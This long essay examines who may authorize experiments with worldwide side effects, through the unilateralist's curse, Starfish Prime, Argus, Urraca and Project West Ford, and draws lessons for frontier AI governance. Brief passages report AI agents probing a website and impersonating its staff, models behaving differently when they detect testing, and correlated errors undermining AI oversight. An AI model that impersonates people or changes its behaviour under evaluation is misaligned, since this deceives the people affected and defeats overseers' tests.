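# Who may authorize an experiment with planetary side effects, and what that means for frontier AI

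## Why it matters who decides

A single government, laboratory or company can decide whether to carry out an experiment that affects people all over the world. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime, and the radiation it left in orbit damaged satellites. In 1963, despite objections from astronomers, American engineers working on Project West Ford placed a belt of copper needles around the Earth to reflect radio signals. Decades later Harvard researchers planned SCoPEx, a balloon experiment on solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight), but abandoned it before any flight. The question of who may authorize such experiments now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a handful of companies decide when to build and release them.

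The sponsor of an experiment, meaning whoever wants it and pays for it, collects most of the benefit, which may be knowledge, prestige, or a military or commercial lead. Everyone shares the risk. In a hypothetical case, an experiment is worth $10 billion to the country that runs it and carries an expected harm of $100 billion, spread evenly over 100 countries. The sponsor's share of the harm is $1 billion, so it comes out $9 billion ahead, while the world as a whole loses $90 billion. A self-interested sponsor with gain *B*, bearing a share *s* of the expected harm *H*, goes ahead whenever *B* is greater than *sH*. If nobody else benefits, the experiment is worth doing only when *B* is greater than *H*. A sponsor that bears a hundredth of the harm will therefore accept experiments whose expected harm is almost a hundred times their benefit.

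The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) define transboundary harm as harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control. The articles, written by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, treat both a low probability of disaster and a high probability of lesser but significant harm as relevant risks. Their definition excludes places that belong to no state, such as outer space and the high seas. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, addressed environmental harm to such areas in a separate resolution. A wider usage of "transboundary harm", which suits experiments in orbit better, covers harm in both kinds of places.

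### From notification to consent

Outsiders' influence over an experiment can vary widely. *Notification* means telling others about a planned experiment without asking for their views. For example, a navy notifies ships when it publishes the dates and coordinates of a missile test so that they can keep clear.

*Consultation* means hearing those who may be affected before deciding, without giving them a veto. Under the 2001 articles, a state can ask for talks if its neighbour plans a hazardous chemical works near the border, and the neighbour must hold them in good faith. If the talks fail, the neighbour may still build. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that any other rule would in effect give the affected state a veto.

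*Prior review* is an assessment of an experiment's likely effects, made by someone other than its sponsor before the experiment starts. SPICE, a British project on reflecting sunlight with particles, had to pass such a review before it could test its delivery equipment outdoors. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) reports that the review led to the test's postponement so that the researchers could consult more widely. The project later dropped the test for other reasons.

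A reviewer may find a serious danger and still lack the power to stop an experiment. That power comes with *authorization*, the decision an experiment needs before it may lawfully or properly go ahead. A nuclear regulator's licence for a new reactor is one example. Under the 2001 articles, a state must require its own authorization for any activity on its territory that risks significant transboundary harm. That state may also sponsor the activity or hope to benefit from it, and the articles let it choose who assesses the risk. Some proposals would give both review and authorization to one independent body. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) reports that the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, wants funders to require this arrangement for climate research with significant risks.

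*Consent* is agreement by the people affected, who can stop the experiment by refusing. Doctors may not enrol a patient who declines to join a drug trial, but they can run the trial without that patient. An experiment on the atmosphere cannot leave anyone out, so either one refusal must stop it for everybody or some collective body must agree on people's behalf.

*Consenting to Geoengineering* observes that writers on geoengineering often require consent but seldom examine it. Many start from a phrase in the *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009), which asked researchers to "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of, those affected". The phrase covers three different controls, and "ideally" makes the strongest, consent, optional. The memorandum suggested national or local agreement for capturing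 carbon dioxide and storing it within one country, and global agreement for putting particles in the stratosphere. In their 2013 paper, Rayner and colleagues added that some societies expect explicit consent, while others assume that citizens consent to a legitimate authority's decisions, whether or not they like them individually. On the second view, a government's approval is enough, so consent differs little from authorization. Rayner and colleagues declined to settle in advance whether any group should be able to veto a field trial.

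### The unilateralist's curse

Selfish sponsors are only part of the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of well-meaning actors will also run too many harmful experiments if each can act alone. They imagined twenty countries that all want the best for everyone, each able to cool the planet with sulphate particles. Nineteen judge that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole world.

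Suppose that ten actors can each run a harmful experiment, and that each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe and going ahead. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. This risk rises with the number of actors, even if each is equally careful, from 41% with five to 88% with twenty.

In the general model, each actor's estimate is the experiment's true value, *V*, plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*, an actor wrongly sees a harmful experiment as beneficial with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 10% chance of misjudgment means the experiment's true value is about 1.3 standard deviations below zero. Actors are more likely to misjudge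 mildly harmful experiments, because a smaller error can make them look beneficial. When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, the chance that at least one of four actors makes this mistake is about half.

If the experiment instead goes ahead only when six of the ten agree, six or more would have to make the same mistake independently, and the chance of that is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800. A majority rule prevents the most extreme estimates from deciding the outcome.

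Giving every actor a veto can block good experiments, because actors misjudge those too. If each of the ten wrongly rejects a beneficial experiment 10% of the time, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. With error rates of 10% in both directions, the rules compare as follows.

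| Who decides | Harmful experiment goes ahead | Good experiment does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten may act | 65% | almost never |
| One designated actor | 10% | 10% |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | almost never | 65% |

These figures assume independent errors, but real actors read the same papers, hire from the same universities and share blind spots. If all ten always made the same mistakes together, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time, regardless of the number of actors. If they instead shared one judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance that someone runs the harmful experiment when any actor may proceed alone would drop from 65% to 38%. Under the six-of-ten rule, the chance would rise from 0.015% to about 5%, removing most of the protection that voting seemed to offer. Milder correlation can do less damage.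 *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, cites a result that majority voting tolerates a certain amount of correlation. A shared leaning towards optimism is a separate problem because it raises every actor's error rate.

Ten reviewers trained on the same assumptions provide far less of a check than ten independent ones. This is also true of AI reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

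People disagree about how serious the curse is outside the model. A thoughtful actor would infer from others' inaction that they probably saw something bad, and would demand stronger evidence before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. If there are fifteen scientists, each right 75% of the time, and all naively follow their own judgment, at least one will publish a harmful paper in almost 99% of cases. In the rational equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. That helps, but the post's formulas still give a harmful paper a 43% chance of being published. A joint decision would be much safer than separate caution, since a majority vote would cut that chance to under 2%.

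Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but questioned how often the curse causes problems in practice. Many institutions already limit it. For example, a chemist can send a doubtful drug candidate on to the next stage because years of safety trials follow. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought that future AI would combine all three.

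Another objection is that much of what people now value began with someone who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some excess boldness did them good. Neither reply settles whether defiance has done more good than harm. The objection is weakest for irreversible experiments, because a society can benefit from many bold failures only if it survives them and can correct them.

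The curse also shows how much the choice of control matters. Notification alone leaves the decision where it was, so the 65% doesn't change. Consultation can correct some errors because the actors share data, but the last optimist may still go ahead. Authorization by national regulators moves the problem from actors to countries, since, as Bostrom and colleagues note, the country with the most favorable view of the experiment is then the most likely to permit it. Requiring universal consent replaces this error with the veto's error. A joint vote does better in theory, but somebody has to choose the voters. If only those able to run the experiment vote, millions of people who would bear the consequences have no vote, and the result may be skewed because actors who thought the experiment was a bad idea may never have built the means to run it.

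### Training runs and deployment

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets or improves those numbers. Software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In later stages, known as post-training, the model attempts tasks such as writing programs, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an international expert assessment, these later stages account for a growing share of the gains.

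Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip doing a million billion operations a second would take some 16,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take about two months. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A rule can apply only to runs above a set FLOP count, called a compute threshold.

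Deployment means putting a model to use. A company can use the model internally, for instance to write the company's software, or offer it to the public. It can also publish the model's parameters, but it cannot recall the copies afterward.

Deploying AI can easily harm people who are neither the developer's customers nor its fellow citizens. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and their victims can be anywhere. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also cause trouble directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff but reached no private data.

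A training run takes place inside a data centre, but it can affect systems outside. Agents practise with software tools during post-training, and if the developer gives them a network connection, or fails to close one, their actions can reach other people's machines. Training also creates the abilities that the model later uses in deployment, and testing may not reveal them all. AAP reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

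A developer that speeds up also has an indirect effect, because its rivals come under pressure to do the same. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the resulting risks fall on everyone, regardless of who builds the system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the players continue no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The unilateralist's curse describes altruists rather than competitors like these, but it can add to their problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for all.

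The number of developers that could go ahead alone is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is scattered among owners who could not mount a frontier run alone, so the estimate does not show how many developers could. It does suggest that an agreement among those five companies would leave out much computing power that others might one day combine.

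## Decision by one government: nuclear explosions in space

In August 1958 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon in the megaton range (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) 76.8 kilometres above Johnston Island, an American possession in the Pacific. The shot, called Teak, and its companion Orange, at 43 kilometres, belonged to a series for studying the effects of nuclear weapons. Hoerlin, a Los Alamos physicist who took part, recalled in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976) that forecasts of the explosions' effects came from inside the weapons programme and were often shaky. In June 1957 a group of Livermore and Rand scientists could not agree on a reliable model of the heat that would reach the ground below Teak. Others asked whether the flash might burn a hole in the ozone layer. They reached no firm answer, but generally felt that the explosion would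 make about as much ozone as it destroyed.

Teak disturbed radio communications across the Pacific and lit the sky as far away as Samoa. On Johnston Island, Hoerlin and his colleagues found seabirds hopping helplessly on the docks. Either the flash had blinded them or its heat had boiled off the oils that waterproof their feathers. Before Orange, the task force covered the neighbouring bird refuge with artificial smoke.

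The government kept the next tests secret, so nobody outside it could object in advance. In August and September 1958, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency, nine ships and about 4,500 men carried out three nuclear explosions over the South Atlantic under the name Argus. The weapons were small, at one to two kilotons each, and exploded at heights of roughly 200 to 540 kilometres. The tests were meant to find out whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons from a nuclear explosion. The first shot came only four months after the decision to go ahead.

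The government published the results about a year later. Hoerlin knew of no complaints about environmental effects, and thought the artificial belts had been too weak to interfere with research. In 1961, however, the physicist Nawrocki complained that the experiments were badly conceived and poorly instrumented, and by May 1962 British members of Parliament were citing Argus as a reason to fear larger tests. The quiet reception in 1959 is therefore weak evidence that scientists would have agreed beforehand, especially since the belts had already faded by then.

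### How an explosion makes a radiation belt

The Earth has natural belts of fast electrons and protons, which James Van Allen of the University of Iowa discovered in 1958. A few months earlier, the physicist Nicholas Christofilos had suggested that a nuclear bomb could create an artificial belt. Hess's *The Man-Made Radiation Belts* traces the idea to Christofilos's work on fusion power, in which magnetic fields hold particles too hot for any solid container. Christofilos proposed using the Earth's magnetic field to hold particles in the same way on a much larger scale.

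When uranium nuclei split, they leave unstable fragments that emit electrons with an average energy of about a million electronvolts. The Earth's magnetic field bends each electron's path into a tight spiral around a field line, with about a million turns a second. The field lines converge towards each pole, and the strengthening field turns the electron back, so it bounces between two "mirror points" about once a second. It also drifts eastward, circling the planet in about an hour. A burst of electrons over one island therefore spreads into a shell around the Earth within hours.

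Trapped electrons are lost mainly by hitting air. Those with low mirror points dip into the atmosphere on every bounce and soon disappear, while others can last for years. Physicists label each shell by a number *L*, which is roughly the distance in Earth radii from the Earth's centre to where the shell's field lines cross the equator. At *L* = 1.4, less than half an Earth radius above the equator, electrons from the 1962 tests lasted a year or more on average, but at *L* = 2.5 they lasted a few days. Hess could explain the slow losses near the Earth by collisions with air, but nobody yet had a good explanation for the fast losses farther out.

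The height of an explosion therefore matters as much as its power. Teak was well over a thousand times as powerful as any Argus shot, but so few of its electrons stayed trapped that its belt lasted only several days, while the Argus belts lasted for weeks.

### The decision to fire Starfish Prime

In 1962 the United States planned to explode a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb at an altitude of 400 kilometres, and this time it announced the test beforehand. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 8 May that the Americans wanted to learn how such an explosion might knock out the radio, radar and other communications on which Western defence depended (Hansard, 1962). The US Atomic Energy Commission had promised to give about four days' public notice of the timing.

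The best-known critic was Bernard Lovell, director of the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England. In a speech that May, quoted by Hoerlin, Lovell asked that projects like this one go ahead only if the international scientific unions agreed. In the Commons, Tom Driberg asked Macmillan to urge the Americans to cancel the test, or at least to "consult fully with international scientific bodies" before preparing further. Other members worried about blindness, fallout and damage to research. Macmillan replied that fallout would be negligible and that scientists disagreed about the effect on the belts. He said that trying to stop the test would be "not only wrong but futile".

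Britain's influence depended on who owned the launch site. Macmillan said in July that he had been "fully consulted" about American tests at Christmas Island, which was British territory. According to Hansard, he said that for Johnston Island, American scientists kept their British colleagues informed "as a matter of courtesy". But a belt of electrons would surround the Earth whichever island the rocket was launched from. On 31 July, Macmillan again pointed out that Johnston Island was American, and Hansard records that the Liberal member Eric Lubbock asked, "Does space now belong to the United States?"

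Lovell did get a limited hearing. Harry Legge-Bourke, a Conservative, proposed that he meet the American scientists in charge. Macmillan instead asked Lovell for a memorandum and passed it to Washington. Hansard shows that on 26 June Macmillan refused to publish the memorandum together with the comments of the government's own scientists. The same day, Driberg relayed a warning from Robert Watson-Watt, a radar pioneer, that the consequences could not reasonably be forecast and might be irreversible.

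President Kennedy had already made light of the issue at a news conference on 9 May, telling reporters that "Van Allen says it's not going to affect the belt, and it's his!" (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). After the laughter, he promised that a decision would be made only after "very careful scientific deliberation" and said that he had read the protests.

It is unclear what Van Allen predicted. After the test, Time magazine reported that a group of American scientists including Van Allen had expected little effect on the natural belt and had thought any added radiation would dissipate in a few days. But in another report, Time credited him with predicting a belt of dangerous radiation around the globe. Both reports can be right only if he expected the danger to pass quickly. Macmillan told the Commons that Van Allen thought it would be scientifically interesting to disturb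 the belts and see how they reacted.

Kennedy approved the shot on 20 June at a meeting with his defence secretary, his science adviser Jerome Wiesner, the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and others. The State Department's *Memorandum of the President's Decisions, June 20* gives Starfish Prime the highest priority, along with another high-altitude shot, Bluegill, and a target date of 4 July. Kennedy withheld approval for Urraca, a smaller explosion planned for 1,300 kilometres. John McCone (1962), the CIA director, explained in *Memorandum for the Record* that Urraca would stretch the operation into August, "and this was considered undesirable". Parts of both records remain secret, and the released parts don't mention radiation belts, satellites or the foreign protests.

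### Forecast and result

Starfish Prime exploded on 9 July 1962 (late in the evening of 8 July in Hawaii). Within minutes, a radio observatory in Peru picked up noise from electrons from the explosion as they drifted east. The next day, the New Zealand Press Association's *Two Weeks Before Bomb Effect Known* reported that scientists still doubted any measurable effect on the Van Allen belt.

| | Forecast | Result |
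|---|---|---|
| Natural belt | Little change, according to most American specialists; serious damage, according to some Europeans | One modest change measured, at low altitude |
| Electron intensity | Lower than what followed | Peak of about 10⁹ electrons per square centimetre per second; natural electrons of similar energy rarely exceed 10⁵ |
| Duration | A few days | About 10% of the trapped electrons left after a year |
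| Satellites | Designers had not planned for such radiation | Three crippled within six weeks, more later |
| Ground | Negligible fallout | No significant local fallout, but street lights failed in Hawaii |

An electromagnetic pulse caused the effects in Hawaii. Gamma rays from the bomb knocked electrons out of air molecules, and Earth's magnetic field deflected them together, producing a burst of radio energy that lasted less than a microsecond. The pulse put out some of Oahu's street lights and probably disabled a microwave relay station on Kauai. John Malik, a contributor to Hoerlin's review, found no rise in radio or television repairs, but warned that transistor equipment would be more vulnerable than the vacuum-tube equipment of 1962.

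The damage in orbit was much more serious. Hess estimated that the type of solar cell on Ariel, a joint American and British satellite, would lose about a fifth of its output after receiving roughly 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre. At the belt's peak intensity, a satellite would receive that dose in less than three hours. Ariel spent only a small part of each orbit at that intensity, so its power supply lasted several days. Two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, stopped transmitting in August. Pieper (1962) described the same rapid loss of power on all three satellites.

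Later accounts give higher numbers because they count different things. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) counts seven satellites lost within months, including Telstar, which was launched on 10 July, the day after the test. By Hoerlin's account, Telstar transmitted until February 1963. It also passed through new radiation from Soviet tests in October, so Starfish Prime may not have caused all the damage to it. Some satellites degraded gradually, so their date of loss is a matter of judgment. Counts of "six or more" are consistent with Stassinopoulos's seven. The popular claim that the test destroyed a third of the satellites in orbit depends on which satellites are included in the total; seven would be a third of 21. Three is the safest number for damage that is well documented and began within weeks.

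Even the number of electrons in the belt was hard to measure. Van Allen (1965), in *Spatial Distribution and Time Decay of the Intensities of Geomagnetically Trapped Electrons*, estimated that 1.3 × 10²⁵ electrons remained trapped after ten hours, or 2.6% of those the bomb's fission products would release. Hoerlin preferred about 5%. In September 1962 scientists at Bell Laboratories, which had built Telstar, had claimed more than 50%. Much of the disagreement arose because Telstar's detectors also counted low-energy electrons that other satellites missed, and analysts assumed that all the electrons counted had energies typical of fission. Stassinopoulos's figure of 10²⁹ electrons released can't be right, because at an average of a million electronvolts each, they would carry almost three times the energy of the whole explosion.

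In April 1963 Macmillan conceded that radiation had increased more than predicted, and that this had become clear within a few days. Michael Foot asked why he had not told the Commons at the time. According to Hansard (1963), Macmillan answered that the Americans had announced it immediately and had "altered the next test accordingly".

### Why Urraca stopped and other tests continued

Kennedy still approved preparations on 10 July, one day after Starfish Prime, to fire Urraca in early August. The government then cancelled the shot to avoid further damage to satellites, as the State Department's editors explain in a note to McCone's memorandum. The cancellation came in July or early August and was based on evidence from orbit, although concern about its timing had nearly stopped the shot in June.

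The pressure came from NASA, whose administrator, James Webb, appealed to Wiesner and reportedly to Kennedy to keep future nuclear explosions at lower altitudes. Fourteen years later, Hoerlin, whose laboratory had proposed Urraca, called this reaction "highly emotional" and regretted the loss of the test. With the much better measurements available by then, he calculated that the explosion would have added less than 1% to the artificial belts. But in the summer of 1962, estimates of how many electrons a bomb could trap still differed by more than a factor of ten, so caution was reasonable even if Hoerlin's figure was right.

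NASA's standing had changed since the spring, when a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quoted its officials saying that nuclear tests had priority over Project Mercury, the programme to put Americans in orbit. In September, Webb and NASA's associate administrator, Robert Seamans, attended a White House meeting on the tests, recorded in the Miller Center's *Meeting on the DOMINIC Nuclear Test Series* (1962). The next day Kennedy told the military, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA to coordinate constantly, and allowed the test schedule to be changed for the next Mercury launch. The State Department's *Record of Action, 504th NSC Meeting, September 6* (1962) also shows that he required White House approval for any public statement explaining the continued tests.

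Four more high-altitude shots followed in October and November: Checkmate, Bluegill Triple Prime, Kingfish and Tightrope. All four took place after the astronaut Walter Schirra returned from orbit on 3 October (Naftali and Zelikow 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). Hoerlin found no evidence that Checkmate, Bluegill or Kingfish produced a lasting radiation belt.

The American government did learn from its mistake, but it learned through NASA, one of its own agencies, which had satellites and astronauts at risk. NASA showed the president the share of the harm that fell on the United States as the experiment's sponsor. British astronomers had objected months earlier, but no equivalent agency represented them in the White House. In 1963 Kennedy adopted a general rule for approving experiments of this kind.

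### The Soviet tests

American restraint over Urraca did not stop the Soviet Union from carrying out three high-altitude explosions, on 22 October, 28 October and 1 November 1962, during and just after the Cuban missile crisis. Each produced a new radiation belt. Hess, writing soon afterwards, knew of no published Soviet measurements of any of them. Outsiders learned about them largely from American and Canadian satellites, including Explorer XV, which the United States had launched only hours before the second explosion.

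These belts were about a hundred times weaker at their peak than the Starfish belt and, by Van Allen's figures, had a mean lifetime of about a month. Location probably explains much of the difference in duration. The Soviet tests took place at higher latitudes, over Kazakhstan, and filled shells near *L* = 2, where electrons disappear quickly. Johnston Island is close to the magnetic equator, so Starfish filled shells where electrons last for years.

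In a note added to his speech after Starfish Prime, Lovell had warned that a few more military explosions by other powers could make the natural belts impossible to study. Hess, who favoured small scientific explosions, thought that large ones could create a belt a thousand times as intense as the Starfish belt and close whole regions of space to astronauts for long periods. According to Hansard, Macmillan declined in March 1963 to seek a separate ban on high-altitude tests because he wanted to end testing everywhere. The test ban treaty signed that summer banned explosions in space.

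### What outside reviewers could have caught

Reviewers with access to the published Argus results could have seen that a strong belt was likely. Starfish Prime would release roughly a thousand times as much energy as an Argus weapon, at a similar height. Van Allen put the total yield of fission electrons at about 5 × 10²⁶. If Earth's magnetic field trapped only 1% of them, and they spread through about 10²⁷ cubic centimetres of space, moving at nearly the speed of light, the flux would be about 10⁸ electrons per square centimetre per second. At 10% it would be about 10⁹, close to the measured peak. The calculation is rough and the true percentage was unknown, but even the lower flux is a thousand times the usual natural level of such energetic electrons.

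The danger to satellites was also foreseeable. Engineers already knew that radiation wore out solar cells, and had given Telstar a more resistant type before the test. A reviewer could have listed the satellites due to cross the new belt and asked how long their cells would last. The public argument instead centred on whether the bomb would damage the natural belt, which was the fear Kennedy joked about. The American specialists appear to have been right about that, but the satellites failed because of electrons the bomb had added.

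Before 1962 physicists estimated indirectly how long electrons would stay in a radiation belt, by dividing the number of particles in the belt by the rate at which they seemed to leak out, and their answers varied widely. The earlier tests gave no clear guide, since Teak's belt had lasted days and the Argus belts weeks. After Starfish Prime the experts overcorrected. Van Allen later found that the lifetimes Lovell, Hess and others predicted in late summer 1962 were about fifty times too long. The longest lifetime he observed was about two years, so their forecasts implied roughly a century.

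An honest review in June 1962 would therefore have given a very wide range for how long the extra radiation would last, perhaps from days to decades. That would still have been useful, because a president who might reasonably accept a few days of extra radiation would have a reason to ask for a smaller or lower explosion first if he heard it could last for decades. Lovell seems to have given roughly this advice. Macmillan said in 1963 that Lovell had been more concerned with the range of possibilities and the large uncertainty than with specific forecasts.

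It is less clear that anyone would have listened. The Harvard Crimson complained in September 1962 that the government heard only scientists "who predicted what it wanted to hear". That description does not fully fit Van Allen, whose team helped to measure the damage and publish it, but he was hardly an outsider. His laboratory had built the instruments that tracked the Argus belts, and the US Navy's research office was paying for the laboratory's satellite work. Macmillan would not name the British scientists who had advised him, so people like Lovell could not challenge their reasoning.

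Even a review that correctly predicted the damage might not have stopped the test. The military wanted to know whether an explosion in space could blind its radars, and Kennedy might have judged that worth the loss of several satellites. No reviewer had the power to make him wait. By April 1963, nine months after the explosion, Macmillan had a group of British scientists studying how experiments in space might harm research, but they had not yet reported.

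## Review by scientists: the West Ford needle belt

In January 1960, almost two years before the first launch, astronomers began to review Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of copper needles around the Earth. They could question the project's engineers directly, which Lovell and the other critics of Starfish Prime never had the chance to do.

The project grew out of the US military's fear of losing long-distance communication. In 1958 long-distance messages travelled either through undersea cables or by high-frequency radio, which bounces off the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air. An enemy could cut the cables, and a nuclear explosion could disrupt the ionosphere, as the Teak test did that August. The US Army asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a system that would be harder to disrupt, and a group of scientists and engineers met weekly that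 summer in a schoolhouse on Cape Cod. Barentine (2025) recounts in *‘Setting Fire to the Last Forest’* that two of them, Harold Meyer and Walter Morrow, proposed a reflector in orbit that nobody could jam or destroy. The Air Force paid for the project and put Morrow, who worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, in charge.

### How the belt worked

A wire half as long as a radio wave strongly scatters the wave. West Ford's transmitters worked at about 8 gigahertz, where the waves are 3.7 centimetres long, so the engineers cut the needles to just under 1.8 centimetres. Each needle was thinner than a human hair and reflected almost nothing by itself, but a station in California could aim its beam at a belt of many millions of them, and a station in Massachusetts could pick up the combined echo.

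The engineers packed the needles in naphthalene, the substance in mothballs, which evaporates in a vacuum. As the package spun, it would throw off needles at up to 3.2 metres a second. A needle thrown forward rises into a slightly higher orbit, takes longer to go round and falls almost 100 kilometres behind the package on each lap. One thrown backward moves ahead by about as much. The needles complete nearly nine laps a day, so those moving ahead meet those falling behind after five or six weeks, and the cloud becomes a closed ring.

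Sunlight was supposed to remove the needles from orbit after the experiment. It pushes very gently on everything in orbit, but it affects the needles strongly because a kilogram of them can present up to eight square metres to the Sun. The push stretches a circular orbit into an oval, which brings the lowest point closer to the atmosphere. Usually the orbit's orientation to the Sun changes and the effect reverses within months. At certain combinations of height and tilt, a condition engineers call resonance, the orientation holds and the lowest point keeps sinking until the needle reaches the atmosphere. Wiedemann, Bendisch and colleagues, in *Modeling of Copper Needle Clusters from the West Ford Dipole Experiments*, describe the band of heights that favours this as only about 300 kilometres wide.

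The belt would have carried telephone calls poorly. Paul Rosen, a Lincoln Laboratory engineer, recalled decades later that it suited short strategic messages such as "Go. Now is the time," and little else.

### The reviewers reverse their advice

Lincoln Laboratory asked for the first review itself. Scientists had complained about the secrecy of Argus, and in September 1959 Morrow and two colleagues took their plan to Lloyd Berkner, chairman of the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences. The Board appointed a committee under Oswald Villard, an electrical engineer at Stanford. By its third meeting, in April 1960, 33 scientists had taken part. They agreed that one belt made from 75 pounds (34 kilograms) of needles was very unlikely to endanger astronauts, disturb radar or contaminate the upper atmosphere. The astronomers also accepted that it would not seriously harm their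 work, provided they were judging only this belt and were not asked to call the experiment necessary or desirable.

On 15 April the committee nevertheless recommended in a confidential report that the Air Force end the project. Its members were "deeply disturbed" by the threat to radio astronomy at short wavelengths. They feared that a successful test would prompt the United States and the Soviet Union to launch denser belts of their own.

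Less than two months later, on 6 June, the committee endorsed the test. Barentine, drawing on the historian Lisa Ruth Rand, reports that Berkner had pressed individual members to drop their opposition, more for political than scientific reasons. Berkner expected the military to launch regardless of the scientists' advice, and thought the scientists would have more influence over the test if they cooperated. The members had also spent those weeks studying how the needles would behave, so better calculations may have reassured some of them. Calculations about a single belt could not settle the fear that others might follow, so the committee asked for openness, a belt lasting "as few years as possible", radio frequencies reserved for astronomy and a search for a more permanent way to communicate.

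The Board argued over the report all day and far into the night at a meeting near Los Angeles. On 30 June it declared that the first test would probably not harm any branch of science, but that it was very concerned about an operational system. It asked the government to declassify the scientific side of the project and called for a committee of radio astronomers to work with the developers.

John Findlay of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory led that committee, which first met in August 1960. Leo Goldberg, a Harvard astronomer, doubted that it could study the plan closely enough. At his urging, the Board added optical astronomers, including William Liller of Harvard and Allan Sandage of the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories. The same committee had to examine Lincoln Laboratory's forecasts and explain the project to worried colleagues.

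Goldberg complained to Berkner in November 1960 and again in January 1961 that the Board had not evaluated the plan thoroughly. Terrill describes the exchange in *Air Force Role in Developing Outer Space Law* (1999). Goldberg argued that if astronomers had to prove the project harmful, they needed the data behind it, which was still secret. Berkner answered that "mere unsubstantiated expressions of fear" would not do, but astronomers could not substantiate their fears without that data.

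The Board did release much of the information. In April 1961 the committee published four articles in *The Astronomical Journal*, and the Board sent reprints to 1,100 members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), 800 of them outside the United States. In one of the articles, however, Liller warned that all his brightness calculations relied on Lincoln Laboratory's figures for how densely the needles would be spaced and how fast they would spread. Neither he nor his foreign readers could check those figures, because the details of the orbit and the dispenser "remain classified".

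Findlay's committee had its biggest practical success that spring, when the launch slipped from May to October. The Air Force had changed its requirements for the rocket, which could no longer reach the resonant orbit, and proposed a different height. Scientists calculated that needles there might stay up for more than 20 years. The committee considered this too long, because nobody could predict how sensitive telescopes would be by then, and urged the Air Force to wait for a rocket that could reach the right height.

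### Kennedy's policy and the astronomers' resolution

Protests grew during the summer of 1961. The French and Belgian academies of science expressed concern, and the American Astronomical Society opposed any contamination of space that would harm basic research. In August the Royal Astronomical Society wrote to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, that it found such a step inconceivable without "the fullest consultation" of astronomers.

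On 11 August Wiesner sent Berkner a policy that Kennedy had approved. The Defense Science Board's *West Ford Communication Techniques* (1965), a study by the Pentagon's scientific advisers, reprints it in full. It makes three commitments:

1. The government would plan no further launches of needles until it had analysed the results of the West Ford experiment, including the findings of foreign scientists.
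2. Any later launch would depend on that analysis and on "necessary safeguards" against harmful interference with space activities or any branch of science.
3. Astronomers everywhere would receive an invitation to observe the belt, timely information for doing so and prompt access to the scientific data.

The policy put conditions on the second belt but not the first. It also left open who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The Defense Science Board read it as implying that scientists would have a chance to judge another belt before launch.

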